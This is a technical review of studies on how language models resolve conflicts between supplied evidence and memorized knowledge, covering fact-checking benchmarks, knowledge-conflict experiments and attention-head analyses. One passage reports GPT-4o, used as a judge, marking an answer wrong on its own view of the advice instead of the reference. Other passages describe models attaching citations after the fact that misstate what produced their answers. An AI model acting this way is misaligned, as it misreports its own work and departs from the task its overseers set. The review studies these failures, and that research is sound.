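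Their test gives a rough check on Deng and colleagues' figures with newer models. With the evidence, the 9B model gave about 153 definite verdicts that were correct. Without it, the model still gave the reference verdict on 27 claims, which corresponds to a sensitivity of about 82. The same calculation gives about 86 for the 27B model. Both are higher than any immediate sensitivity in the table. The comparison is loose because the datasets differ and because this test removed all the annotated evidence at once, whereas the first round of Fact-Ablated Evaluation removes only what the model cited.

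### Sentences that the deletion misses

If a model keeps its verdict after the deletion, that suggests it relied on memory, but only if the remaining text no longer settles the claim. The program doesn't check this. It deletes the sentences the model cited, which may not be the ones that settle the claim.

On FEVER, Llama cited 69.4% of the gold evidence sentences, so about three in ten were still in the document after the first deletion. Deng and colleagues report that Llama gave the right verdict and cited at least one gold sentence on 76.27% of claims, 6.81 points below its plain accuracy. So on another 6.81% of claims, it was right but cited only other sentences. These claims lost no gold evidence, so repeating the verdict may have been correct. They can account for at most 6.81 of the 46.7 points that remained after the first deletion. The figures don't show how many other claims lost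 one gold sentence but kept another that was enough by itself.

A cited passage may support a verdict without having produced it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, had Qwen2.5-7B answer questions from five passages and end every sentence with a citation. They then copied four words of an answer into a passage that the model had not cited for it, and asked again. In one case, the model had named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. When four words of that answer were added to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article was still there. The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0% of the statements on one set of Wikipedia questions, and for 14.8%, 9.1% and 2.9% on three other sets. Because the experimenters had altered the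 text, these figures do not measure how many ordinary citations are false. They show that a model may choose its citation by matching words, so a program that deletes the cited passage may leave the useful one in place.

*SelfCite* (2025) checks citations by measuring how far the probability of the model's response drops when the cited sentences are removed, and how far it drops when only those sentences are kept. If the response becomes unlikely without the cited sentences but stays likely with them alone, they were both necessary and sufficient. Probabilities can also show that a verdict has become less certain without changing, which the scores in Fact-Ablated Evaluation can't show.

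Repetition in the document is a problem for this test even when the citations are good. Thorne and colleagues report that 31.75% of FEVER's claims had more than one suitable evidence sentence. For the claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an expert who searched all of Wikipedia added 34 sentences, mostly from lists of his films. A model that cites one of many such sentences in each round would still have good evidence after four deletions. Deleting the gold evidence instead of the cited sentences wouldn't fully solve this, because the annotators didn't find every suitable sentence.

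People can judge whether the shortened documents still settle the claim. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) trained three older and much smaller models, BERT and two of its relatives, on FEVER. They then removed one sentence from the gold evidence and collected 200 cases in which all three models kept their correct verdict. Annotators judged the remaining text sufficient in 81 of them, either because the removed sentence had not mattered to the claim (61 cases) or because the rest of the text repeated what it said (20 cases). In the other 119, the models should have withdrawn their verdict.

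About 40% of the apparent failures in that sample were therefore not failures. The share may differ for Llama, which had no such training and itself chose which sentences to delete, but it is large enough that counting kept verdicts without checking them gives a poor estimate of how much a model relies on memory. Switches to NEI were more reliable. When all three models switched, annotators agreed that the evidence was insufficient in 178 of 200 cases.

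### Deleting any text can change a verdict

A fall in accuracy after a deletion also needs a comparison, because a shorter document may change some verdicts whichever sentences are missing. Khan and Bhuyan show how an edit can mislead without one. In one version of their experiment, they planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different statement. Every original answer had cited that passage, but after the planting the model cited it somewhere in its answer in only 79% to 90% of cases. Without the original rate for comparison, the planted words would seem to have strongly encouraged the citation, when they had lowered the rate.

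The matching comparison for Fact-Ablated Evaluation would delete the same number of sentences that the model had not cited, but Deng and colleagues don't report one. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) comes closer. It uses 190 claims in each of four languages, with fact-checkers' articles as evidence. When Shah deleted the 40% of sentences most similar to the claim, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the English claims fell from 80.00% to 55.79%. Deleting 40% of the sentences at random caused a nearly equal loss on the German claims, from 70.53% to 49.47%.

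Targeted deletions generally lowered accuracy more than random ones, as expected if the model used the relevant sentences. But random deletion also removes some relevant sentences, so it doesn't isolate the effect of losing irrelevant text. Shah also counted only REFUTED as correct, so a justified switch to NEI scored the same as a mistaken answer.

### Guesses and misreadings

A model that gives a verdict when it should abstain is not necessarily recalling anything. Recent models do this even with the evidence left in place. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave several of them AVeriTeC claims with the annotated evidence and allowed them to answer that it was insufficient or conflicting. Only 35 claims were labelled as having insufficient evidence, and GPT-5.6 Terra returned SUPPORTS or REFUTES for three of them (8.6%), Claude Sonnet 5 for seven (20.0%) and gpt-oss-120b for ten (28.6%).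 Xu also used a dataset built from revisions of Wikipedia sentences. On 50 claims from it that lacked enough evidence, the rates for these three models and a fourth ranged from 38% to 48%.

Random guessing can't explain most of the verdicts that models kept in Fact-Ablated Evaluation. A model that picked SUPPORTS or REFUTES at random after each deletion would often switch between them. Deng and colleagues found such switches in 1.00% of cases for Llama on FEVER, and in no more than 2.98% for any model on any dataset. Guessing from the claim's wording is harder to rule out, because the wording stays the same in every round. A model that treats negated claims as false, for example, would give the same verdict each time and appear to remember the fact.

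The leftover text can also mislead a model into a verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues describe a case from a system in which copies of Qwen 3.5 9B propose quotations for and against a claim and another copy checks them. The claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, and the packet contained only passages written for other claims. One of these named a prank website called React 365 as the source of an unrelated statement. The system took this to mean that the claim came from a prank website and returned REFUTES. Neither memory nor real evidence produced the verdict. (The same model, when it judged the packet directly, abstained.)

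Pavlíček and colleagues don't treat a definite verdict without the annotated evidence as a clear error, because their packets could still contain relevant passages by accident. Across the four set-ups they tested, between 63% and 81% of such verdicts matched the reference label. These matches could come from the model's memory or from relevant passages in the packet.

### Why the later rounds carry more weight

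Deng and colleagues note that a low score in the first round can mean either that the model relied little on the sentences it cited or that it cited the wrong ones. Further rounds help to show which. If the model kept its verdict because of another sentence, it will probably cite that sentence next, and the program will delete it. If the verdict came from memory, the model should keep it even after these deletions, because the program only removes text from the document.

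On SciFact, GPT-4o-mini kept 37% of its initial accuracy after one deletion but less than 1% after four, so the first round alone can be misleading. If the model could have reached the verdicts that survived the first round from memory alone, and did so when the evidence was missing, deleting more text wouldn't have removed nearly all of them. Most must have depended on something relevant, or at least citable, remaining in the document. On FEVER, the same model still had 22% of its initial accuracy after four rounds, and Llama had 32%. Of all the verdicts in the experiment, these are the most likely to have come from memory. One would expect more of them on FEVER, whose claims are about popular Wikipedia subjects, than on SciFact, whose claims are about specific research findings.

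A model's end-state score depends on whether it falls back on its memory once the text is removed, so knowing more doesn't guarantee a higher score. Qwen-2.5-32B kept less than 5% of its accuracy on FEVER, although a model of that size probably remembers at least as much about famous people and places as Llama-3.1-8B does.

If the model cites no sentence in one round, or cites one that doesn't exist, nothing is deleted and the next prompt is the same, so a repeated verdict adds no information. Some of the accuracy that remains in round four may therefore come from claims that still had relevant sentences in the document. Reporting how much text was left for each claim would show whether this happened.

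### The same claims without a document

The most useful addition would be to have the model judge each claim without a document and compare that answer with its verdict after the deletions. Deng and colleagues have a prompt for this, but they use it only to compare activity inside the network. Using it on each claim the model first judged correctly would divide the results into four groups.

| Verdict after the deletions | Verdict without a document | Most likely explanation |
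|---|---|---|
| Kept | The same | Memory or the claim's wording was enough |
| Kept | NEI or the opposite | The remaining text still influenced the verdict |
| NEI | The same | The model could answer alone but held back |
| NEI | NEI or the opposite | The deleted text supplied what the model lacked |

Fact-Ablated Evaluation wrongly counts the claims in the second row as signs of memory. Those in the third row would show that a model can have the answer in memory and still give it only when the text establishes it, which is the behavior developers want when they need grounded verdicts.

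Only the prompt with a document restricts the model to the evidence, so a model might answer in one case and abstain in the other because it followed each prompt's instructions. Running the claims a third time, with that restriction and an empty document, would avoid this problem. Any definite verdict in that run must come from memory, the claim's wording or a guess.

None of these additions would show whether the text determines the model's verdict. A model may reach a verdict from memory and add a citation afterwards, which *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* calls post-rationalization. Once the program has deleted every suitable sentence, such a model may find nothing to cite and answer NEI. It would score well on sensitivity, yet it might have given its original verdict even if sentence 1 had said that Queen formed in Stockholm.

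## Giving the model evidence that contradicts what it believes

To learn what a model does when a text contradicts its memory, an experimenter has to find out which verdict the model gives without any evidence, then supply a text that supports the opposite verdict.

Sun and colleagues designed PAVE (Prior-Aware Verifier Evaluation), which gives models evidence that contradicts what they believe, and ran it on seven language models. Each model kept more than half of its confident errors after seeing accurate evidence. In question-answering experiments, by contrast, recent models almost always follow a passage that contradicts what they believe.

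### How PAVE sorts claims

In PAVE, the model first judges the same claim several times without evidence (ten in the main experiment), and may answer only "support" or "refute". The sampling is slightly random, so a model without a settled answer can give different verdicts. A claim counts as known if all the verdicts agree and unknown otherwise. Each verdict is also right or wrong, which gives four groups: confidently right, confidently wrong, uncertain but right, and uncertain and wrong.

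A model that supports the Queen claim ten times out of ten is confidently right about it. Consistency is only a proxy for knowledge, because a model that refutes every negated claim regardless of what it knows is also consistent. But consistency does track the model's probabilities. In a check on 500 claims with GPT-4o-mini, the probability of the chosen verdict was close to 1 when repeated verdicts agreed and varied much more when they didn't.

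The model then judges the claim again with a text that contradicts the verdict it gave without evidence. This text is accurate evidence if the model was wrong and counterfactual evidence if it was right. GPT-4o wrote the counterfactual evidence in one of two ways. For entity substitution, it replaced the names, dates and places relevant to the claim with others of the same type. For semantic counterfactuals, it made up a realistic passage that refutes a true claim or supports a false one.

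The claims come from a pool of 10,866 that human fact-checkers had judged, including rumors from the website Snopes and statements by American politicians from PolitiFact. Sun and colleagues dropped any claim on which a model declined to answer, so the models may have been scored on somewhat different claims.

### Correction, persistence and Margin

Besides the correction rate (CR), which it measures with accurate evidence, PAVE reports the persistence rate (PR), the share of right verdicts that stay right when the model gets misleading evidence. (PR is not the K in the formula for evidence gain, which described right verdicts under accurate evidence.) The difference between following good texts and following bad ones is the Margin:

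Margin = CR − (1 − PR) = CR + PR − 1

A model that follows every text has CR = 1 and PR = 0, while one that ignores every text has CR = 0 and PR = 1. Both have a Margin of zero, so Margin measures how well a model tells good evidence from bad, not how much it relies on evidence in general.

The headline Margin in the PAVE results is the sum of the Margin for confident verdicts and the Margin for uncertain ones, so it can run from −2 to 2. Only 7% of DeepSeek-v3's verdicts are uncertain, but they contribute nearly half of its headline Margin (0.110 of 0.235). Opposite results can also cancel out. On PUBHEALTH, a set of health claims, Phi-4 had a Margin of about −0.10 on confident verdicts and +0.10 on uncertain ones, so its headline Margin was −0.0008.

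The last column below avoids this by applying the formula to all of a model's claims together, using the published error rates before and after the model sees the evidence.

| Model | Claim-only accuracy | CR, confident errors | PR, confident right verdicts | Headline Margin | Margin over all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 64.17% | 40.75% | 71.70% | +0.235 | +0.137 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 60.00% | 43.65% | 56.33% | +0.085 | +0.072 |
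| Phi-4 | 42.33% | 42.76% | 49.43% | −0.004 | +0.024 |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.72% | 29.75% | 50.59% | −0.115 | −0.172 |
| Mistral-7B | 14.74% | 26.36% | 71.59% | −0.190 | −0.111 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.51% | 24.73% | 40.23% | −0.521 | −0.331 |
| Llama3-8B | 61.25% | 30.80% | 29.95% | −0.661 | −0.356 |

DeepSeek-v3 stays at the top and Llama3-8B at the bottom, but Phi-4 moves from just below zero to just above it, and Mistral-7B overtakes Qwen3-32B. Mistral-7B's claim-only accuracy of 14.74% gives reason to doubt its whole row. Guessing at random between two verdicts would score about 50%, so either the model leaned heavily towards the wrong verdict or something went wrong in the scoring.

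### True texts and false texts

In every model except DeepSeek-v3, misleading evidence reversed confident correct verdicts at least as often as accurate evidence corrected confident wrong ones. Gemini-2.5-Flash changed about 44% of its verdicts in both cases, while Llama3-8B changed 70% of its correct verdicts and only 31% of its wrong ones.

Qwen3-32B had the highest accuracy without evidence, 87.72%, but this fell to 44.70% when it was given misleading evidence for the claims it had judged correctly. This is a worst case, because every one of those claims came with a false text, and few search systems would return false texts that consistently. Sun and colleagues contrast this drop with DeepSeek-v3's smaller one, from 64.17% to 45.06%, but the two models finish less than half a point apart. Qwen3-32B's persistence rate on confident verdicts, 50.59%, is a rough figure because its standard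 deviation was 23 percentage points, compared with 2 for DeepSeek-v3.

Larger models seem to do better. In the Llama 3 family, Margin rose with size across models of 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, reaching 0.50 for the largest. Persistence fell between 3 and 8 billion parameters, then recovered at 70 billion, where the correction rate also rose markedly. The largest model was therefore better at accepting accurate texts, and it did not accept more false ones. The size of the improvement is unclear because the discussion of this result describes only the two smallest models as having negative Margins, while the main results give the 8-billion model a Margin of −0.661. The two analyses may calculate Margin differently.

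The correction rate can depend as much on the choice of claims as on the choice of model. Llama3-8B corrected 73.59% of its confident errors on PUBHEALTH, compared with 30.80% in the main test, while its persistence rate hardly changed (30.71%).

### Did the accurate evidence settle the claims?

The negative Margins are more likely due to the false texts being clearer than the true ones than to their being false. GPT-4o wrote the semantic counterfactuals specifically to support or refute a claim. The accurate evidence came with the datasets, and some of it barely addresses the claim.

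One claim, labeled false, is that Mitt Romney gave Massachusetts government health care that was bankrupting the state. The accurate evidence is that Romney signed the state's health care law nearly five years earlier and that many people see the law as a blueprint for federal legislation, with nothing about the state's finances. A model that wrongly supported the claim would have no reason to change its verdict after reading this, but PAVE would count keeping the verdict as a failure to accept correction.

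Some of the false texts had the opposite fault and did not contradict the claim. In Sun and colleagues' example of entity substitution, the claim is that Russian troops captured a village in Ukraine's Sumy region in 2025, and the altered evidence describes an offensive from Germany into Poland in 2026. Both could be true, so a model that still supports the claim has not shown that it resists contrary evidence. Three people checked 100 of the counterfactual texts and judged that 88% were misleading in the intended way. They did not check the accurate evidence.

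Except for Llama3-8B, the models persisted in their beliefs less when given semantic counterfactuals than when given entity substitutions. This may be because a whole passage written to contradict a claim does so more clearly than a passage with a few names changed.

The claims that models got confidently wrong may also have been harder or had doubtful labels. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could have GPT-4o rewrite the accurate evidence in the same style as the false evidence. If correction rates then rose sharply, unclear texts would explain the earlier low rates better than the models' resistance to correction.

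### Events after the training data

A second part of PAVE uses the 3,995 true claims about recent events, all of which the models had got wrong on their own. Accurate evidence corrected 94.81% of Llama3-8B's confident errors and 90.90% of Qwen3-32B's, but only 28.65% of Gemini-2.5-Flash's and 24.39% of Phi-4's.

The only possible answers were "support" and "refute", so each model must have answered "refute" to these true claims when it had no evidence. When it was given evidence, the correct answer was always "support". A model that answers "support" whenever it sees a text on the same subject as the claim would therefore get a perfect score without learning anything from the text.

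One claim is that Chelsea beat Paris Saint-Germain 3–0 in the final of the 2025 Club World Cup. The evidence gives the finalists, the date and the stadium, but not the result. A careful reader would choose "not enough information", which was not an option. Llama3-8B's high score may therefore owe a good deal to accepting claims that the evidence doesn't settle, and Phi-4's low score to rejecting them. Adding false claims about the same events, such as that Paris Saint-Germain won, would show which model was using the evidence.

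Sun and colleagues conclude that models accept new knowledge more readily than they revise wrong beliefs. The results for Llama3-8B and Qwen3-32B fit this conclusion, since both corrected about three times as large a share of their confident errors on recent events as on older claims. Phi-4 and Gemini-2.5-Flash corrected a larger share on the older claims. Even Llama3-8B and Qwen3-32B may have answered "refute" by default when an event was unfamiliar, in which case the evidence didn't contradict anything they remembered.

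### Question answering, from stubborn to compliant

Before PAVE, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) tested models with altered passages in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They took questions with passages that answered them and replaced the answer throughout each passage. One altered passage on the First World War stated that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. When they asked whom the United States had fought, the model still answered Germany.

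They measured this with the memorization ratio, p_o / (p_o + p_s), where p_o is the share of questions that get the original answer and p_s the share that get the substitute. The ratio excludes answers that match neither, and there can be many of these. They fine-tuned T5, an early text-generating model from Google, on two sets of questions. The version trained on Google search questions returned the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and the one trained on news questions in up to 75%. The ratio rose with model size.

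Much of this memory came from the fine-tuning. For the model trained on search questions, the ratio was 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in the fine-tuning data and 1.5% on other new questions. A low ratio doesn't always mean that a model used the passage instead of its memory, because, as *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out, the model may never have learned the original answer. Longpre and colleagues counted only questions that the model had answered correctly with the unaltered passage, but it could have taken those answers from the passage.

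Longer inputs did not remove the effect entirely. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), memorization was still between 2% and 15% even when the experimenters altered every passage the model received.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that swapping names made passages incoherent. For example, a reader has good reason to doubt a text that says London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. They had ChatGPT write a new passage to support each false answer, such as one describing the royal palace and government offices in Néma, the supposed capital of the Kingdom of France. They used only questions on which a model's own answer was stable. When models were given only these new passages, the memorization ratio on questions about named people and things was 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4 and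 at most 15.8% across all eight models.

Newer models behave the same way. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models a single false sentence followed by a question about it. For example, one prompt stated that David Nutter directed the film *Supercock*, then asked who directed it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer to 99.1% of 450 questions, GPT-5.5 to 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 97.6%. DeepSeek V3 gave it in 94% to 97% of cases, depending on how well known the subject was. Only Llama 4 Maverick gave the false answer noticeably less often, and it still did so for 72% of the best-known subjects.

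PAVE also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, and texts of either kind changed less than half of their confident verdicts. The choice of models therefore can't explain why the two experiments' results differ. The experiments used different instructions, answer formats and evidence, and any of these could matter.

### The instruction

When Sun and colleagues included the evidence in the prompt, they told the models to answer "Based on the provided information and your internal knowledge". This gave the models' memory equal standing with the text, so keeping an earlier verdict was consistent with the instruction.

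Jeripity Venkata tested how much such wording can change. He put the same false sentences beside 100 questions and gave two different instructions. When he told the models to use only the document, all five followed it essentially every time. When he told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, the results spread out:

| Model | Gave the false answer when told to use its own knowledge |
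|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70.8% |

The difference in instructions could explain the whole gap between the two experiments for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It followed the text in 44% of PAVE's confident cases, which is between its results under the other experiment's two instructions. For DeepSeek V3, the instructions can't explain the whole gap. It gave the false answer to 70.8% of questions even when told to rely on its own knowledge, yet in PAVE, under a milder instruction, it accepted only 28% of the misleading texts and 41% of the accurate ones.

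Having already answered a question can also make a model keep its answer. When Jeripity Venkata had the models answer first and then told them in the same conversation that a new source disagreed, GPT-5.5 changed its answer on 84.0% of questions and DeepSeek V3 on 53.4%. The models were more likely to keep their answer when the subject was famous. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer on 95.3% of questions about the least-known subjects and 71.7% of those about the best-known. But PAVE's prompts with evidence don't include the model's earlier verdicts, so having already answered can't explain its results. The fame of the subject might, because widely reported rumors and political statements, often with published fact-checks, are more likely to be in a model's training data than the director of an obscure film.

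### The task

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, tested models on the same conflicts in different tasks. They used questions with two documented answers, found out which one a model favored, and gave it a passage supporting the other. They also wrote passages supporting implausible answers. If a model attributed the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to boulders from an asteroid impact, a plausible passage would attribute them to Mars's gravity and an implausible one to a dance party.

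Passages that contradicted what the models believed made little difference when the models only had to copy a sentence. When they had to answer questions from the passage and ignore what they knew, all six models did worse if the passage contradicted them. GPT-5.2 relied too much on its memory in this task and lost about 31 points on the implausible passages. It relied too much on the passage when it had to answer from its own knowledge and ignore the text. Its accuracy in that task was 89.2% with a passage that agreed with it, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an implausible one.

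These results suggest why the question-answering figures are so high. The model can copy the answer from a sentence that names David Nutter as the director. To check a claim, it has to infer a verdict that the text doesn't state, so its memory has more opportunity to interfere.

The earlier work offers some support for this. Xie and colleagues also used a set of true-or-false questions, which resemble claims more closely than questions about names do. Seven of their eight models kept their own answer more often on this set. GPT-4's memorization ratio rose from 8.9% to 13.0%, and that of Vicuna-7B, a small open model, rose from 1.7% to 44.9%. But the true-or-false questions also required several steps of reasoning, which may be the cause instead.

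By contrast, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that rewriting a set of sentence-completion items as claims to verify did not change the mechanism the models used to choose between text and memory. So changing the format alone may have little effect when the text remains short and direct.

### Artificial and real evidence

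All the conflicts in these question-answering studies are artificial to some degree. Hagström and colleagues compared two artificial datasets with DRUID, their own dataset of 1,329 claims from fact-checking sites. They paired each claim with a summary of the fact-checkers' article and up to four passages that a program found with Google and Bing. Annotators marked whether each passage supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient. About half of the passages had no clear stance or did not contain enough information to settle the claim.

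Their measure compares the probabilities that a model gives to the answers True, False and None without the evidence and with it. If an answer's probability rises from p to q, its change is (q − p)/(1 − p), the share of the possible rise. If it falls, the change is (q − p)/p, the share of the possible fall. The score, accumulated context usage (ACU), is the average of the three changes, with the sign reversed for the two answers that the evidence should make less likely. It ranges from −1 to 1.

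Suppose the evidence refutes a claim, and the probability of False rises from 0.4 to 0.7, that of True falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and that of None stays at 0.1. As fractions of the largest possible change in each direction, the changes are 0.5, −0.6 and 0. Reversing the signs of the last two and averaging all three gives (0.5 + 0.6 + 0)/3, or about 0.37. A negative score would mean the model had moved away from the evidence.

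Hagström and colleagues tested two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B. On the artificial datasets, the models used supporting evidence heavily and often moved away from refuting evidence. On DRUID, which contains real evidence, they used supporting evidence less and rarely moved away from either kind. The real evidence also conflicted less often with the models' memory. Without evidence, Llama 3.1 8B gave verdicts that contradicted 97% of the supporting texts in one artificial dataset and 58% of those in DRUID.

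The researchers found no single feature of a text, such as its length or its similarity to the claim, that predicted well whether the models would use it. The source mattered more. Passages that refuted the claim had more influence when they came from fact-checking sites, perhaps because such articles discuss the claim directly and state a conclusion.

This finding matters for PAVE because PAVE measures correction mostly with real texts and persistence with artificial ones. If the type of text changes how far a model follows it, the two rates are not directly comparable, and a negative Margin is weak evidence that a model prefers falsehoods. The finding is also a reason not to expect models to follow evidence almost completely, as Jeripity Venkata's did, when a search engine supplies a long page that only partly addresses a claim.

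The instruction has the most direct support of the three explanations, because Jeripity Venkata changed only the instruction and the answers changed by 29 to 94 percentage points. Unclear evidence is a good explanation for PAVE's low correction rates, but not for DeepSeek-v3's resistance to texts written to mislead it. Having to give a verdict instead of a name might explain that resistance, but no experiment here isolates this factor for a large model. An experimenter could test all three explanations by giving one model the same claims under several instructions, with retrieved and rewritten versions of the accurate evidence, and asking for both the disputed fact and a verdict. Sun and colleagues took a more practical approach, a method that chooses between the model's two verdicts based on how stable each one is.

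### When the model is the judge

Researchers often use one language model as a judge to grade another model's answers. The judge decides whether each answer matches a reference answer, which is much like checking a claim against a text. If the judge relies on its own knowledge instead of the reference answer, it can distort measurements of whether other models rely on their own knowledge.

Sun, Bai and Dredze compared GPT-4o's grades with those of human annotators on 50 answers. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.79 between GPT-4o and the humans and 0.90 between the humans. Among the disagreements, the researchers found cases in which GPT-4o had followed its own knowledge instead of the reference.

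In one of them, the question was whether a toothache can be treated at home, and the reference answer was yes. The passage recommended sanding down the decayed part of the tooth and applying motor oil. The model under test repeated this advice, as it should have, since it was asked to answer from the passage. GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous and incorrect, although it also wrote that the answer agreed with the reference on the main point.

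Fifty answers are too few to show how often this happens, and a trained reluctance to approve harmful advice may have contributed to the toothache verdict. Sun, Bai and Dredze suspect that stronger models could be more biased as judges, but they tested only GPT-4o as a judge. The risk of bias is greatest in experiments with counterfactual evidence, where the answer that follows the text is false by design. A judge that marks such answers down makes the tested model look less faithful to its evidence than it was. In their own experiments, Sun, Bai and Dredze replaced most of the free-text answers with multiple-choice ones, which a program can score without any knowledge of the subject.

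## What happens inside the network when text and memory disagree

Most research on how the network handles this conflict uses a simpler task than claim verification. The prompt states a false fact, such as "The capital of France is Rome", and then asks for the capital. The model can answer Rome, from the prompt, or Paris, from memory. Because each answer is a single word, researchers can follow both through the network and see where one becomes stronger than the other.

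A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers, its hidden state. The hidden states pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two things to every one of them:

x_ℓ = x_{ℓ−1} + a_ℓ + m_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is a token's hidden state after layer ℓ, a_ℓ comes from the layer's attention heads and m_ℓ from its feed-forward block. An attention head brings in information from earlier tokens, so it can carry "Rome" from the first sentence to the place where the answer will appear. The feed-forward block works on each token separately and can add facts the model learned in training. The last token's hidden state after the final layer determines the next word.

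### Context heads and memory heads

The terms "context head" and "memory head" come from Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*. They studied how two older models, GPT-2 XL (which has 1,200 attention heads) and GPT-J, responded to false sentences about capitals that the models could name correctly unaided. By blocking the flow of information between particular tokens, they found that the last token first takes in what is being asked. In later layers, it draws on the false sentence for both the wrong answer and a cue for recalling the right one. When GPT-2 XL answered Paris despite a sentence naming Rome as the capital of France, blocking its access to "Rome" made Paris more likely, but blocking its access to "France" in the same sentence made Paris less likely.

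Jin and colleagues then scored every head by how strongly each answer depended on that head's output. In the middle and later layers, some heads contributed mainly to the answer in the prompt (context heads) and others mainly to the remembered answer (memory heads).

They also tried prompts that contained both a true and a false sentence. GPT-2 XL gave the true answer 97.6% of the time, and it seemed to copy that answer from the true sentence instead of recalling it. A model may therefore take an answer from the text even when it has the same answer in memory.

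### What switching heads off can show

An attention head may be active whenever the model answers "Rome" but not contribute to that answer. To test whether it contributes, researchers set the head's output to zero or to its average value and check whether the answer changes.

Jin and colleagues switched off attention heads in eight models with up to 13 billion parameters. Switching off a small share of heads that made remembered answers less likely raised the average share of remembered answers from 49.7% to 93.7%. Switching off heads that made answers from the prompt less likely raised the share of those answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. Heads chosen using questions about capitals also affected other kinds of facts, but sometimes much less. On a dataset about countries, for example, GPT-2 XL's share of remembered answers rose only from 37.2% to 50.9%. Jin and colleagues caution that these heads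 may have other functions, and that they did not test how switching them off affected the models' other abilities.

A head's role can also change with the prompt. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) switched off heads in Gemma 2B, a small Google model. When the prompt stated a falsehood in one sentence, switching off one head raised the probability of the false answer by 0.13. When a coherent passage supported the same falsehood, switching off that head lowered the probability by 0.17. Two of the four heads with the largest effects reversed in this way. They conclude that the most influential heads carry information from both the prompt and the model's memory, and that the input determines which one prevails.

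The effects of intervening on several heads don't add up. When the model was given a coherent false passage, the remembered answer had a probability of 0.03. This rose to 0.12 when Li and colleagues intervened on the most effective head and to 0.24 with the top three, but fell to 0.14 with the top ten. Changing an early head alters what later heads receive, so a head that helps when changed alone may not help in combination.

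Even a clean result shows only that the model needs the head, not what information the head carries. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows this with arithmetic on clock times in Qwen2.5-7B. Switching off five heads damaged the answers, and restoring the leading head's output over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. If that output carried the operation "add", moving it from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add. The move did make the addition prompt's answer more likely, but moving the output between two prompts with the same operation had a slightly larger effect, so the head was carrying something broader about the prompt than the operation. Similarly, a context head may help Rome reach the output without being where the model selects Rome over Paris.

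### The same heads before and after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning further trains a base model, which only continues text, to follow requests. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) asked whether this training causes different attention heads to resolve conflicts between text and memory ("rewiring") or changes how strongly the existing heads affect the answer ("gating"). They compared base and tuned versions of three small models on 764 facts (870 for Gemma), most of them about which sport an athlete plays.

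Each falsehood came in two forms. The terse form stated it in one sentence, such as "The name of the capital city of Russia is Tokyo", then repeated the sentence with the city missing. The coherent form added invented evidence, such as a royal palace in Tokyo and a listing on the Russian government's website. The table gives the share of prompts on which the model followed the falsehood.

| Model | Terse, base | Terse, tuned | Coherent, base | Coherent, tuned |
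|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.675 | 0.263 | 0.983 | 0.954 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.645 | 0.220 | 1.000 | 0.878 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.870 | 0.369 | 0.997 | 0.992 |

Fine-tuning made all three models much less likely to follow a terse falsehood, but hardly changed their response to a coherent one. In a few of the cases where a model stopped following the falsehood, its answer matched neither the text nor its memory. Gemma gave such answers on 0 prompts before tuning and 48 after, which accounts for less than 6 points of the 50-point drop in how often it followed the falsehood.

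Pandere and colleagues interpret this as scepticism towards unsupported contradictions. But the coherent form also repeated the false answer three to five times and ended with an explicit question, so coherence may not be the only cause. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 models in *Memory vs. Context?* and found that a coherent passage made all 31 more likely to follow the prompt. They also inserted about 128 tokens of unrelated prose on plant cells between a short false statement and the question. In Pythia 2.8B, a small research model, this alone raised the rate of following the prompt from 29% to 93%, but in other model families it often lowered the rate.

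Tuning does not make all models less likely to follow short false statements. Fouilhé and colleagues compared base models with their tuned versions on six kinds of facts. After tuning, answers from memory were 12.7 percentage points less common in the Qwen3 family and 20.9 points more common in Ministral-3 Instruct, a Mistral model. Rewording the question could change the rate by up to 95 points. Pandere and colleagues gave the tuned models plain text, without the chat formatting that such models normally receive. In Jeripity Venkata's experiments, much stronger tuned models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, followed a single false sentence almost every time.

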